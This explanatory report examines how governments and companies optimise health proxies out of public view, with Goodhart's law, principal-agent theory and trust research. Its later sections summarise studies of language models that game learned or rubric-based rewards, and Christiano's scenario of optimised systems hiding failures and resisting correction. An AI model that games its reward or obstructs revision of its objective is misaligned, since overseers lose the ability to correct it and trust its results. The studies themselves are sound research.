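# Hidden optimisation of citizens' health measures by governments and companies, and its effect on trust in public institutions

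## Health measures, hidden aims and trust

Governments, insurers and hospitals use software and payment rules to raise or lower numbers that stand for health or good care, such as spending per patient, waiting time, denied claims or predicted survival. This optimisation is hidden when the people it affects do not know that it is happening or which number it targets. Patients and benefit claimants can seldom check what a programme aims at, so they have to trust the institution that runs it. They may trust it less once they learn the aim.

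Some hospital programmes offer extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex illnesses. When there are too few places, staff may offer them first to the patients whom software scores highest. That score can be a prediction of each patient's cost, even though doctors and patients assume it measures medical need. Cost usually rises with need, because sicker people use more care, but it understates the need of people who receive less care than their illness calls for. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found this problem in a widely used commercial algorithm in the United States, where Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score.

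The programme's goal is to meet need, which medical records do not measure directly. Predicted cost is the proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of a goal that is hard to measure. The objective is the quantity that owners build, train or pay a system to raise or lower. Optimisation means choosing actions that move the objective as far as possible, whether a model or people under incentives make the choices. In the hospital's case, optimisation happens twice. Developers fit the model to minimise its errors in predicting cost, and the hospital then fills its places with the patients whose predicted cost is highest. If there are a hundred places, they go to the hundred patients with the highest predicted cost, who may not be the hundred with the greatest need. Predicting cost perfectly would not make the two groups overlap more.

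Proxy drift is the widening of a gap of this kind as optimisation continues, so a gap at a single moment is not yet drift. Drift would begin if clinics learned that billed services move a patient up the list and started ordering more of those services. Patients' scores would then rise even though their health had not changed.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The best-known rule about proxies comes from monetary policy. In 1971 the British authorities adopted a new way of managing money and credit. Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, described the experience that followed as "troublesome and at times unhappy" in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984). Some statistical relationships would have weakened anyway in 1973 and 1974, with the oil shock and a sharp rise in inflation. But according to his first-person account in *Goodhart's Law* (2018), the breakdowns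 seemed most extreme in the quantities that the authorities had chosen as targets. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in July 1975, he presented this as a law, meant as a humorous aside, that an observed statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, explains that the law concerns regularities that are statistically significant but depend heavily on the institutions in place when the data were collected. For example, the past cost of patients' care tracks illness fairly well in records from a time when nobody's care depended on past cost. Once care depends on it, the institution that produced the records has changed. Later writers mostly use a looser version of the law, that a measure tends to lose its value once people use it as a target.

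Donald Campbell, an American social scientist, reached a related conclusion in the 1970s from the evaluation of public programmes. Campbell's law states that the more a society uses a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the indicator, and the more likely the indicator is to distort the social processes it is meant to monitor. His examples included police departments judged by the share of crimes they solved. Officers could improve the figure by not recording complaints, which made it inaccurate. They could also improve it through plea bargains that distorted the justice process, in which a burglar got a lighter sentence for confessing to a string of unsolved burglaries, some of which he had probably not committed. Campbell conceded that his evidence was mostly anecdotal.

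Goodhart's law and Campbell's law overlap, and people often treat them as one, but they predict different losses. Under Goodhart's law, a relationship stops holding once an authority uses it to control outcomes, even if nobody cheats. Campbell's law concerns people with something at stake, and it predicts damage to the activity being measured as well as to the figures. The failure of a cost-based score is closer to Goodhart's case, because a prediction model has no stake in the result. Campbell's law applies to the staff and contractors around the model, who have budgets and bonuses to protect. Neither law predicts how large the loss will be or how soon it will come, so each programme needs its own measurement.

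Campbell also wrote that people in Chicago distrusted voting statistics but trusted the census, although the vote had elaborate safeguards and the census had few. He thought this was because jobs, money and power had long depended on the votes, while until recently hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions. On this view, people judge a number partly by what those who keep it stand to gain from it, which they can do only if they know how it is used.

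### How an aim comes to be hidden

An aim counts as hidden here if the people affected do not know about it, whatever the reason. They may have been deceived, or the aim may be part of a payment formula in a published contract that no patient has read. Three situations differ enough to need separate treatment.

In some cases, people aren't told that the system exists. An insurer might screen every claim with software and send refusals that read as though a doctor had considered each one.

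In other cases, people know about the system but not its objective or how it is paid for. A hospital might tell patients that a program helps plan their discharge without telling them that the supplier earns a fee for each bed-day saved.

An objective can also have effects that the people who set it have not noticed. A health service might adopt a cost-based score in good faith, without anyone on its staff realising that it will rank people too low if they struggle to reach a clinic.

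The distinction between unnoticed consequences, non-disclosure and concealment matters for both blame and proof. An outside analyst with the right data can discover an unnoticed consequence without knowing what the measure's owners intended. Proving concealment requires evidence that particular people knew and chose not to tell, such as contracts, internal messages or testimony. A skewed score is not evidence of that. Many cases fall between the two and are plain non-disclosure, where a company cites trade secrecy or an agency never thought to mention the matter. Calling all of these cases "concealment" would assume an intent to hide before anyone has shown it.

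### What trust in an institution consists of

Much research on trust starts from a model of workplace relations in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), which defined trust as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". This willingness rests on an expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the person trusting, whether or not that person can monitor or control them. A patient who cannot inspect a scoring system is vulnerable in this way to the people who run it.

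Mayer and colleagues traced trust to three perceived qualities of the other party:

- Ability is the set of skills that gives someone influence in a particular field. It does not carry over: a hospital may be excellent at surgery and poor at buying software.
- Benevolence is the extent to which the other party seems to want to do good to the person trusting, apart from any selfish profit motive.
- Integrity is adherence to principles that the person trusting finds acceptable. It includes a match between words and actions. A firm that consistently pursued profit at all costs would be keeping to a principle, but it would not earn a high rating from anyone who rejected the principle.

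People also differ in how readily they trust others in general, which is a stable trait in the model. This trait has the most influence before they know anything about the other party.

The model helps to distinguish reactions that a single question about trust would combine. A patient who learns that the hospital's list ranked patients by cost may conclude that the staff did not understand their own software, that they cared more about the budget than about her, or that they knowingly misdescribed it as a ranking by need. These are doubts about ability, benevolence and integrity respectively, and a better algorithm would address only the first. The model seems to predict that an unnoticed consequence mainly hurts an institution's reputation for ability, while an undisclosed payment rule hurts its reputation for benevolence and integrity. Mayer and colleagues did not test this prediction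 on algorithms or public bodies.

They built the model for two specific parties in an organisation, and its benevolence component does not transfer well to public institutions. Benevolence implies a personal attachment, like a mentor's to a protégé, and a health ministry has no such attachment to each of several million patients. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, uses a version made for the public sector. Brezzi, González and colleagues (2021), in *An updated OECD framework on drivers of trust in public institutions*, divide the sources of trust that governments can influence into competence and values. Competence covers responsiveness, meaning services that meet people's needs, and reliability, meaning the capacity to anticipate needs and reduce uncertainty. Values cover openness, integrity and fairness.

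Openness is the part of the OECD's public-sector framework that matters most for hidden aims. Mayer and colleagues treated openness as part of integrity or benevolence, but the OECD framework lists it separately. It includes giving people accessible information so that they understand what government is doing. A ministry that never mentions its scoring system falls short on openness even if it has told no lie and the system works well.

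The two traditions also define trust differently. Mayer and colleagues define it as a willingness to take a risk. The OECD's *Drivers of trust over time* (2026) defines it as a belief that a person or institution will act consistently with one's expectation of positive behaviour. From here on, institutional trust means the expectation that a public body is competent, well-intentioned and honest, which is closer to the OECD's definition. The choice of definition affects what counts as a measurement of trust. Mayer and colleagues point out that people can cooperate without trusting when they have no alternative or when someone else will punish bad conduct. Steady attendance at the only clinic in a district is therefore weak evidence that its patients trust it.

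Survey results on trust also depend on which institution people are asked about. In the OECD's 2025 survey, on average across 33 member countries, 40% of people had high or moderately high trust in their national government and 43% had low or no trust. Trust in the national government was most strongly associated with people's views of how it decides complex policy questions. Experience of everyday services was much more strongly associated with trust in the civil service and local government than with trust in the national government. These associations do not establish cause, but they suggest that a scandal over a scoring system could seriously reduce trust in the body that ran it while hardly changing people's answers about the national government.

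### When a loss of trust is correct

People's trust in an institution can change independently of how trustworthy the institution is. Patients who believed that the hospital ranked them by need trusted it on a false premise. If they trust its list less after learning the truth, their trust has become more accurate. A campaign to restore the old level of trust without changing the list would make it less accurate again.

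Surveys cannot establish whether an institution deserves trust. The three qualities in Mayer and colleagues' model are the trusting person's perceptions. Brezzi and colleagues describe survey questions meant to measure trustworthiness by asking how likely a public body is to behave well in a given situation, but the answers are still expectations. Finding out how the body actually behaves requires auditing its decisions or examining its records.

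Trust can also fall too far. Someone who learns that an insurer used a hidden score may sensibly question the next refusal, or may stop believing unrelated public health advice. Brezzi and colleagues distinguish mistrust from distrust, and a fall in a trust score could reflect either. Mistrust is a watchful, questioning attitude that leads people to inform themselves, and they call it a critical element of democracy. Distrust involves cynicism and an expectation of betrayal, does not necessarily depend on how the institution performs, and tends to end in withdrawal or defiance. They list large scandals among its causes, especially those that reveal a lack of integrity or fairness. An agency that set out to raise its trust score without changing its conduct would again be optimising a proxy.

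### What different kinds of evidence can show

Three claims need separate evidence, and no single method can establish them all: that a health measure diverged from the goal it stood for, that the government or company hid its aim, and that trust in public institutions fell as a result.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Formal models | Conditions under which pursuit of a proxy harms the goal | Whether a given hospital or agency meets those conditions |
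| Laboratory tests of AI systems | Drift as it happens, in a setting where researchers can also measure the goal | How large the effect is in a public service |
| Studies of performance targets | How staff respond when a number brings rewards or penalties | Effects of secrecy, where the target was public |
| Audits of algorithms in use | The gap between score and need among real patients | What the owners knew |
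| Released records and official inquiries | What officials and suppliers knew, and what they told people | How common such cases are, since inquiries tend to follow failures |
| Experiments on disclosure | Whether learning of an aim changes what people say about trust | Whether they would react the same way over their own care |
| Surveys and behaviour after real cases | Whether trust changed | Whether the disclosure caused the change |

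Researchers would need to apply several of these methods to one case to show that hidden optimisation of a health measure reduced trust. As far as the published record shows, no documented case combines AI optimisation of a population's health measure, concealment of that aim, and a measured loss of trust as a result. Obermeyer and colleagues measured a gap between cost and illness, but did not show that anyone hid it or that patients lost trust. The OECD measures trust in whole institutions, not the effect of exposing a particular algorithm. Evidence of a complete case may still exist in sealed contracts or court files.

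One practical reason for the gap is that measuring a loss of trust requires knowing how much the affected people trusted the institution before the disclosure. Ideally, researchers would also know how trust changed over the same period among similar people whom the system did not affect. While an aim stays hidden, outside researchers have no reason to survey those patients. Once it is disclosed, they have no earlier measurement unless a general survey happened to include enough of them.

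## Why optimising a proxy can defeat its purpose

A proxy can become a worse measure of its goal even when the target is public and everyone involved is honest. People who earn more for one part of a job tend to give less attention to the rest, and selecting the highest scores also tends to select the cases where the score is most inflated. Economists and AI researchers have modelled both effects mathematically.

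### Strong pay for a measurable task

Principal-agent theory is the branch of economics that studies delegation. A principal, such as a health ministry, relies on an agent, such as a hospital, whose interests differ from its own and whose effort it cannot fully observe. In the standard version, the agent has one task, and stronger performance pay produces more of what the principal wants. The main drawback is that such pay makes the agent's income riskier. Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) gives the agent several tasks and reaches a different conclusion.

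In a simple case of their model, the agent puts effort m into a task that the principal can measure and effort u into a task that the principal cannot. This effort costs the agent C(m, u) and brings the principal a benefit B(m, u). The principal observes only x = m + ε, where ε is random measurement error, and pays a wage

w = αx + β

where β is a fixed salary and α is the extra pay for each unit of measured performance. The agent increases m until one more unit costs as much effort as it earns in pay. If the two tasks compete for the same time and attention, every increase in m makes u more costly to supply, so the agent supplies less of it.

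When measurement error is negligible, the best rate of performance pay is

α = B₁ − k × B₂

where B₁ is the benefit of one more unit of measured effort, B₂ is the benefit of one more unit of unmeasured effort, and k is the amount of unmeasured effort that the agent gives up for each extra unit of measured effort. Suppose B₁ is 10, B₂ is 16 and k is one half. The best rate is then 10 − 8 = 2, although a ministry that looked only at the measured task would pay 10. In the full formula, the rate falls further as the measure becomes noisier and the agent more averse to risk.

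Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider an extreme case in which effort is fully interchangeable between the tasks and the job is worth nothing unless the unmeasured task is done. Any bonus for the measured task then draws all the agent's effort to it, so the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus. This holds even if the agent does not mind risk, but it depends on people being willing to do some work without a bonus because they do not dislike it.

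Their leading example was a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Opponents said teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, and that a fixed salary would be better than a bonus based on the few things tests can measure. Under certain conditions, the model shows that the opponents would be right. More generally, the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentives should be for any task that competes with it.

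### An agency with 100 hours to divide

The loss can be calculated in an invented example. An agency divides 100 hours of staff time between m hours of measured care, such as completed appointments, and u hours of unmeasured care, such as explaining a treatment. The true value to patients is 10√m + 10√u, so each extra hour of either kind adds less value than the one before. The agency's metric is only 10√m.

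| Hours of measured care | Hours of unmeasured care | Metric | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 44.7 | 134.2 |
| 50 | 50 | 70.7 | 141.4 |
| 64 | 36 | 80.0 | 140.0 |
| 81 | 19 | 90.0 | 133.6 |
| 100 | 0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

An even split gives the highest true value to patients, 141.4, with a metric of 70.7. An agency that maximises the metric spends all 100 hours on measured care, which brings both figures to 100. The metric is then 41% higher than under the even split, and the value to patients is 29% lower.

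Most of that loss comes at the end. Moving from 50 to 64 hours of measured care raises the metric by 13% and reduces the value to patients by only 1%, while moving from 81 to 100 hours raises the metric by 11% and reduces the remaining value by a quarter. An agency that began at 20 hours would at first have made patients better off by pursuing its metric, so an honest evaluator could call the policy a success after the first year. Someone who sees only the metric cannot tell when the policy begins to do harm, because the metric keeps rising throughout the table.

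### Four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law

Neglect of unmeasured work is only one way a proxy can diverge from its goal. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. They start with a regulator who cannot observe the goal G and therefore accepts only options whose metric M is above a threshold. The health examples that follow are hypothetical.

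The regressional mechanism needs nothing more than an imperfect measure. Suppose a ministry ranks clinics by one year of patient outcomes, and a clinic's score is its true quality plus luck:

M = G + noise

Both terms are distances from the average. If they are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and equal variance, the expected quality of a clinic with score M is M/2. This follows from symmetry. Quality and luck have the same distribution, so on average neither accounts for more of the score than the other, and the two must add up to M. A clinic that scores 10 points above average is therefore, on average, only 5 points better than average. With unequal variances the expected quality is

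E[G | M] = M × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(noise))

so if luck varies three times as much as quality, the ministry should expect only a quarter of the score to be real.

Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable with any inexact metric, but it is the mildest of the four. A higher score still indicates a better clinic, and the ministry's mistake is to expect too much. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, says this effect seems the easiest of the four to overcome, using Bayesian statistics. Here, that means shrinking each score towards the average by the fraction above. The correction can change the ranking, because luck affects scores more at clinics with few patients.

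In the extremal mechanism, optimisation pushes the measure outside the range in which people observed its relationship with the goal. A hospital might find that, among patients who stay between four and seven days, those who leave sooner recover better. If managers then push the average stay towards one day, patients will go home before complications appear. The original finding may have been a simplification that fitted only ordinary stays, or recovery may work differently in the first few days. Records of ordinary stays contain little evidence of either problem.

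In the causal mechanism, a proxy is correlated with the goal, but changing the proxy does not bring about the goal. People who attend yearly check-ups may be healthier partly because a secure job and good transport make it easier both to attend and to stay well. If a ministry telephones people until attendance rises, their jobs and transport stay the same, and their health may not improve at all. An authority can also change the metric directly, for example by restarting the waiting-time clock whenever a hospital moves an appointment. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this kind of failure can happen even when nobody misunderstands the system, because the regulator's own action breaks the relationship.

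The adversarial mechanism requires another party with different goals. If a clinic earns a bonus for every patient whose blood pressure is below a threshold, staff can repeat each reading until it passes, or remove the most difficult patients from the register. Manheim and Garrabrant call responses to such rewards cobra effects, after a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. A party can also exploit a measure without any bonus from the regulator. A software supplier that knows how a ministry will judge its product could submit trial results only from the hospitals where it happened to do well. Campbell's law, about the corruption of indicators that affect decisions, belongs mainly to this group.

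Secrecy can reduce gaming, but it does not address the other three mechanisms, which are luck, extreme values and mistaken causes. Staff find it harder to game a number they do not know, so an agency has a reason to hide some details of a metric from the people it assesses. That reason does not apply to most patients, because they could not manipulate the metric.

### When the errors are extreme

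The reassuring result for the regressional case depends on normally distributed noise, which rarely takes very large values. Errors can instead be heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. When the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is very large, the most likely reason is that one of them is enormous, rather than both being fairly large.

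Suppose a ministry scores 10,000 clinics whose true quality has a standard deviation of 10 points. The scores are exact except at ten clinics, chosen at random, where a recording fault adds 100 points. If the ministry rewards the 1,000 highest-scoring clinics, 990 of them will deserve it, and the group's average quality will be about 17 points above the mean. If it rewards only the top ten, it will almost certainly pick the ten faulty records, and those clinics are expected to be no better than average. In this simplified version of a heavy tail, stricter selection removes the whole benefit of selecting by score.

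Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version of this result while studying how developers train language models. Developers often train a model on a reward that is itself learned from human ratings, so the reward U is the sum of true value V and an error X. One of the proofs covers a rule that accepts only outputs with a reward above a threshold t. If V and X are independent, X is heavy-tailed in a slightly strengthened sense, and the tail of V is sufficiently lighter, then

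E[V | X + V ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞

As the standard becomes stricter, what passes it is eventually no better on average than the original pool. If instead the error's tail falls off fast enough, as it does for normally distributed noise, and V has no upper limit, the expected value of what passes grows without limit.

The outcome can be worse than a return to the average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) studied errors that follow a power law, a common heavy-tailed pattern, with a thicker tail than the goal has, in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They found that among the highest scores, the measure and the goal were negatively correlated, so higher scores tended to indicate worse results.

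These theorems do not show that health measures have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues found that the two reward models they tested appeared mostly light-tailed, but they warn that heavy tails are common in real-world data. They also note that the assumption that error is independent of true value seems not to hold in practice. A later formalisation, *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), does not rely on that assumption. In health data, the assumption fails whenever the error depends on who the patient is. The gap between predicted cost and need is a systematic error of this kind. Shrinking every score towards the average would leave people who struggle to get care just as far down the list.

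### Leaving out something that people value

In the 100-hour example, the metric measures appointments perfectly and goes wrong only because it omits everything else. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied omissions of this kind in general. They model a person who cares about L attributes of the world and a machine whose objective covers only J of them, where J is smaller than L. They make four main assumptions:

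- The person always prefers more of any attribute, if the others stay the same.
- Resources are limited, so the machine eventually has to reduce one attribute to increase another.
- Each attribute has a lowest possible level.
- The machine improves its objective in small steps and continues as far as the limits allow.

They first prove that if this process settles at some final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. If an omitted attribute were above that level, the machine could reduce it further to get more of something in its objective. This need not be a disaster, since the lowest level might be tolerable.

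Their main theorem adds the condition that, loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns usually satisfy this condition. If an omitted attribute can then fall far enough, optimising the incomplete objective will eventually push the person's utility to or below any given level, however low. This is true of every fixed objective that leaves something out, whichever attributes it includes and whatever method the machine uses. The condition is also necessary, because without it there is some incomplete objective, and some way of optimising it, that does not end this badly.

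The size of the loss depends on how far unmeasured care can fall. In the 100-hour example, it cannot fall below zero hours, so the loss stops at 29%. If neglect could also injure patients, for instance because nobody checked for dangerous drug combinations, the loss would be larger.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrated the theorem with a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but put only the first two into the objective. Total utility rose at first, then levelled off and fell. The eventual loss occurred whichever two attributes the objective included. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton later measured a similar rise and fall in trained language models.

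Complete objectives are rare for the same reason complete contracts are. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares designing an AI system to drafting a contract, since both require translating broad intentions into terms that another party can act on. The comparison has since reached legal scholarship, where *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) applies principal-agent theory and the common law of agency to AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

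### Whether society gets what it measures

The models above describe one principal and one objective. In *What failure looks like*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019) extended the concern to a whole society. He argued that trial and error works well for goals that are easy to measure over short periods, such as persuading someone to vote for a candidate, but badly for goals such as helping that person decide which candidate deserves the vote. Institutions already favour what they can measure, and machine learning would widen the gap between the two kinds of goal by searching through far more strategies than people could try.

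He distinguished, for example, reducing reported crimes from preventing crime, and raising people's reported satisfaction from helping them live well. He expected that law enforcement optimised to reduce reported crimes would eventually create a false sense of security, hide information about its failures and suppress complaints. He conceded that people would manage for a while by noticing problems, improving the proxies and restricting the worst abuses. But he thought this repair work would eventually become too complex for human reasoning and would itself come to depend on systems that pursue easily measured goals. There may be no single moment when people agree that something has gone wrong.

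Christiano's argument suggests how optimisation can become hidden without anyone initially deciding to hide anything. If a health service has a target for fewer complaints, making complaints harder to file will improve the number, but it will also remove the evidence managers would need to discover the problem.

The economist Robin Hanson replied, in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, that this fear does not fit the large economic literature on delegation. Economists usually model agents as perfectly rational, and they typically find that delegating to them causes limited losses. Hanson knew of no finding that smarter agents cause more trouble when other things are equal. He added that a twelve-year-old monarch would not obviously do worse by choosing more capable advisers. Economists do find that delegation becomes harder when actions are hidden, outcomes are noisy, agents are hard to replace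 or agents can coordinate with one another.

Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, concluded that existing models do not contradict Christiano's scenario but provide little information about it. Christiano told them he was concerned that AI systems would accumulate influence from the ordinary losses that occur when people delegate tasks, and use it later, a possibility the models do not cover. He did not expect the losses from each task to be unusually large. Hanson objected to their summary of his view, because he had said only that the burden of argument lies with those who think AI is radically different from the cases economists have studied.

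In the multitask model, the agent is perfectly rational, yet the damage stays limited because the principal knows which task is unmeasured and reduces the bonus in response. Hanson is therefore right that an agent's intelligence does not by itself make delegation fail. The two sides seem to disagree about whether this protection will last. It depends on the principal understanding what is missing, and Christiano predicts that this understanding will erode. His essay is a forecast and contains no measurements of whether that is happening.

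### When a proxy stays safe

In the models, a proxy is less dangerous under weak pressure. In the 100-hour example, patients lose almost nothing from moderate pursuit of the metric, and in the ranking of clinics, a generous cut-off works much better than a strict one. A rule that gives scarce places to the top 1% of scores applies very strong pressure, even if nobody's pay depends on it.

More complete measures also help, even if they are imperfect. Suppose the agency with 100 hours changes its metric to 10√m + 5√u, which gives unmeasured care half its proper weight. An agency that maximises this new metric will spend 80 hours on m and 20 on u. True value is then 134.2, which is 5% below the best possible level, compared with 29% when the metric left out u. The example somewhat overstates the benefit, because it makes the first few hours of neglected care worth a great deal. The agency would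 also have to find a way to measure u, and a poor measure would introduce new errors and opportunities for gaming.

If no measure of u exists, Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend splitting the work between employees. One does the tasks that are easy to measure and earns strong performance pay, while another does the rest for something closer to a fixed wage. A hospital could pay its laboratory for processing samples quickly without offering nurses a similar bonus. The approach is less useful in a consultation, where the same doctor has to keep to time and notice what the patient hasn't mentioned.

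Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two further protections. First, the machine could leave every omitted attribute exactly as it was, so that any gain on a suitably chosen objective is a real gain. They acknowledge that this is difficult when the list of omitted attributes is long and partly unknown. Second, the person could revise the objective at regular intervals so that it always covers whatever matters most at the time. They prove that each step then brings an improvement, as long as the attributes still differ in how much they matter and the machine meets three conditions: it must not destroy omitted attributes for no benefit, it must change the world slowly compared with the time between revisions, and it must not interfere with the person's ability to revise the objective. If the machine might sacrifice omitted attributes for almost nothing, the only safe choice in their model is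 to switch it off at once.

### Where public agencies depart from the models

Several assumptions behind these protections are doubtful for public agencies. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the principal has one settled view of what the work is worth. A health agency answers to ministers, courts, taxpayers and patients, who may disagree about how much a shorter wait is worth compared with a longer consultation. Until someone settles that disagreement, there is no single formula for true value, and choosing a metric can settle it without anyone saying so.

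The principal in the model also bears the loss when unmeasured work suffers, which gives it a reason to weaken the bonus. In a public service, much of that loss falls on patients, who did not write the contract and often cannot go elsewhere. A ministry that gets credit for the metric and hears little about unmeasured work may choose strong incentives even if it understands the multitask problem. Some of the conditions on Hanson's list probably apply too. Outcomes are noisy because a patient's recovery depends on much besides the care, and an agency with one established software supplier may find that supplier hard to replace.

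In the multitask model, fixed pay works because people will do some unrewarded work willingly. That assumption may suit public services better than software. Many nurses will explain a treatment whether or not anyone counts the minutes, which limits the damage from a bad target. A program that ranks patients, however, will give no weight to anything outside its objective unless its developers add a constraint.

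Frequent correction may be the hardest condition to meet. It requires someone who can see how the objective affects the attributes it omits and who has the power to change it. A contract may fix the objective for years, and the harm from a missed explanation or an early discharge may appear much later in another institution's records. Patients and their families can often notice what a measure leaves out. But if they do not know what the service is trying to maximise, each may take a rushed appointment or a refused treatment for an isolated lapse, and nobody will report a pattern to the people who could correct it.

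## Laboratory tests of AI systems trained on a proxy

In a laboratory, researchers can choose both the goal and the proxy, train an AI system on the proxy alone, and measure the goal throughout training. Hospitals and ministries can rarely do this. Most of these tests use language models, the programs behind chatbots, because developers routinely train them on an imperfect measure of what people want.

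### How training on a learned reward works

A language model first learns to predict text, which does not by itself make it a helpful assistant. To improve its answers, developers ask people to mark the better of two answers to the same question. People cannot read every answer that a model writes during training, so the developers use these comparisons to train a second model, called a reward model, which gives each answer a score that predicts how much people would like it. The developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

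A simpler method, best-of-n sampling, leaves the language model unchanged. The model writes n answers to a question, and the system returns the one with the highest score. A larger n means stronger selection.

In both methods the score is a proxy for what people want, and it can be wrong in unintended ways. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. A language model trained on such a score can score higher by apologising more, whether or not its answers improve.

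### The rise and fall of the true score

Checking a proxy against human judgement throughout training would be very expensive, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the OpenAI researchers Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model in place of human judges. They defined its "gold" score as the true goal and used the model to label pairs of answers. They then trained smaller reward models on those labels as proxies, and optimised a language model against the proxy scores. The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

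They measured the amount of optimisation by how far the model's answers had moved from those of the original model. The usual measure of this is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and d is its square root. The gain in gold score, R, closely followed one of two curves:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects the initial benefit of optimisation, and β reflects how quickly the proxy's errors erode it. Under best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at about 37% of the distance at which it falls to zero.

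Under best-of-n, this distance grows slowly as n increases, because the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the gold score would peak at about 150 candidate answers, and the gain would disappear at about 24 million. Reinforcement learning can move the model much further, since each step starts from the model the previous step produced. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

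Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but a larger language model did not exploit the proxy more. With 6 billion adjustable parameters instead of 1.2 billion, the gold score peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. This gives some support to Hanson's view that more capable agents do not necessarily make delegation worse, but the main comparison covered only two model sizes. Gao and colleagues also warned that their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy strategically, and that the curves might not hold for models that could.

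Ordinary random error cannot explain the fall, because selecting on a score with normally distributed noise still improves the goal on average. The researchers attributed the fall mainly to the extremal mechanism, in which optimisation produces answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. Their experiment shows that optimisation caused the fall, since they controlled how much optimisation was applied and knew the true score throughout. But that true score was another model's output, so the experiment could not measure any gap between it and what people actually want.

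### When the fall happens, and how far it can be delayed

The pattern also appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve from reinforcement learning also fitted results from methods that train a language model directly on preferences, with GPT-4's judgements used as a stand-in for the true goal.

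Stronger selection on an imperfect proxy does not always lower the true score. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues proved in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) that, under best-of-n and some related methods, the expected true score changes direction at most once as selection strengthens. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simple case of a proxy that overstates every answer's quality by the same amount. Such a proxy still ranks the answers correctly, so stronger selection does no harm.

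*Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that performance depends on how accurate the proxy is among the best answers, because strong optimisation concentrates there. Khalaf and colleagues built an example with 60,000 answers in which the proxy was exactly right except among its own top scores, where higher scores meant worse answers. Even when this affected only the top 5%, always taking the highest-scoring answer was a mistake once there were about 50 candidates. Choosing at random but favouring high scores gave a true score about 10% higher. Setting this rule correctly requires some measurements of the true score. For a hospital that ranks patients by predicted cost, the equivalent would be to have clinicians directly assess the needs of a sample of patients.

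Better data also delays the fall, but the returns diminish quickly. Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one, in which the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min{log M, K})

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. A developer should therefore let K grow only as fast as log M. Going further risks optimising the proxy's errors. Taken literally, the formula means that 500 times as many comparisons would raise the achievable gain by only about 40%.

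They tested the rule with 600 to 300,000 comparisons and a gold model of 70 billion parameters. The rule explained at least 97% of the variation in the peak score when the labels had no noise. For the smallest proxy model, a plain log M fitted almost equally well, so the rule's exact form is less certain than the slow growth. They have not tested the rule with human preferences.

Another remedy is to collect new comparisons during training, which resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommendation to revise an objective regularly. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add β × d × log k to the gold score. Going from one round to ten would therefore help as much as going from ten to a hundred. They extrapolated this from their curve and did not test it experimentally.

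### Medical answers graded by checklist

Some developers now replace the single learned score with a rubric for each question, a checklist of criteria that a good answer should meet, such as mentioning a warning sign. A grading model marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. This is closer to how inspectors and ministries judge public services, since they also use lists of indicators that anyone can read.

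Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model on medical questions, using another model to grade its answers against set criteria. They used a cheap, fairly weak grader in one run and a stronger one in another. Three leading models from different companies then marked the same answers against the same criteria. With the weak grader, the share of newly credited criteria that all three outside models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

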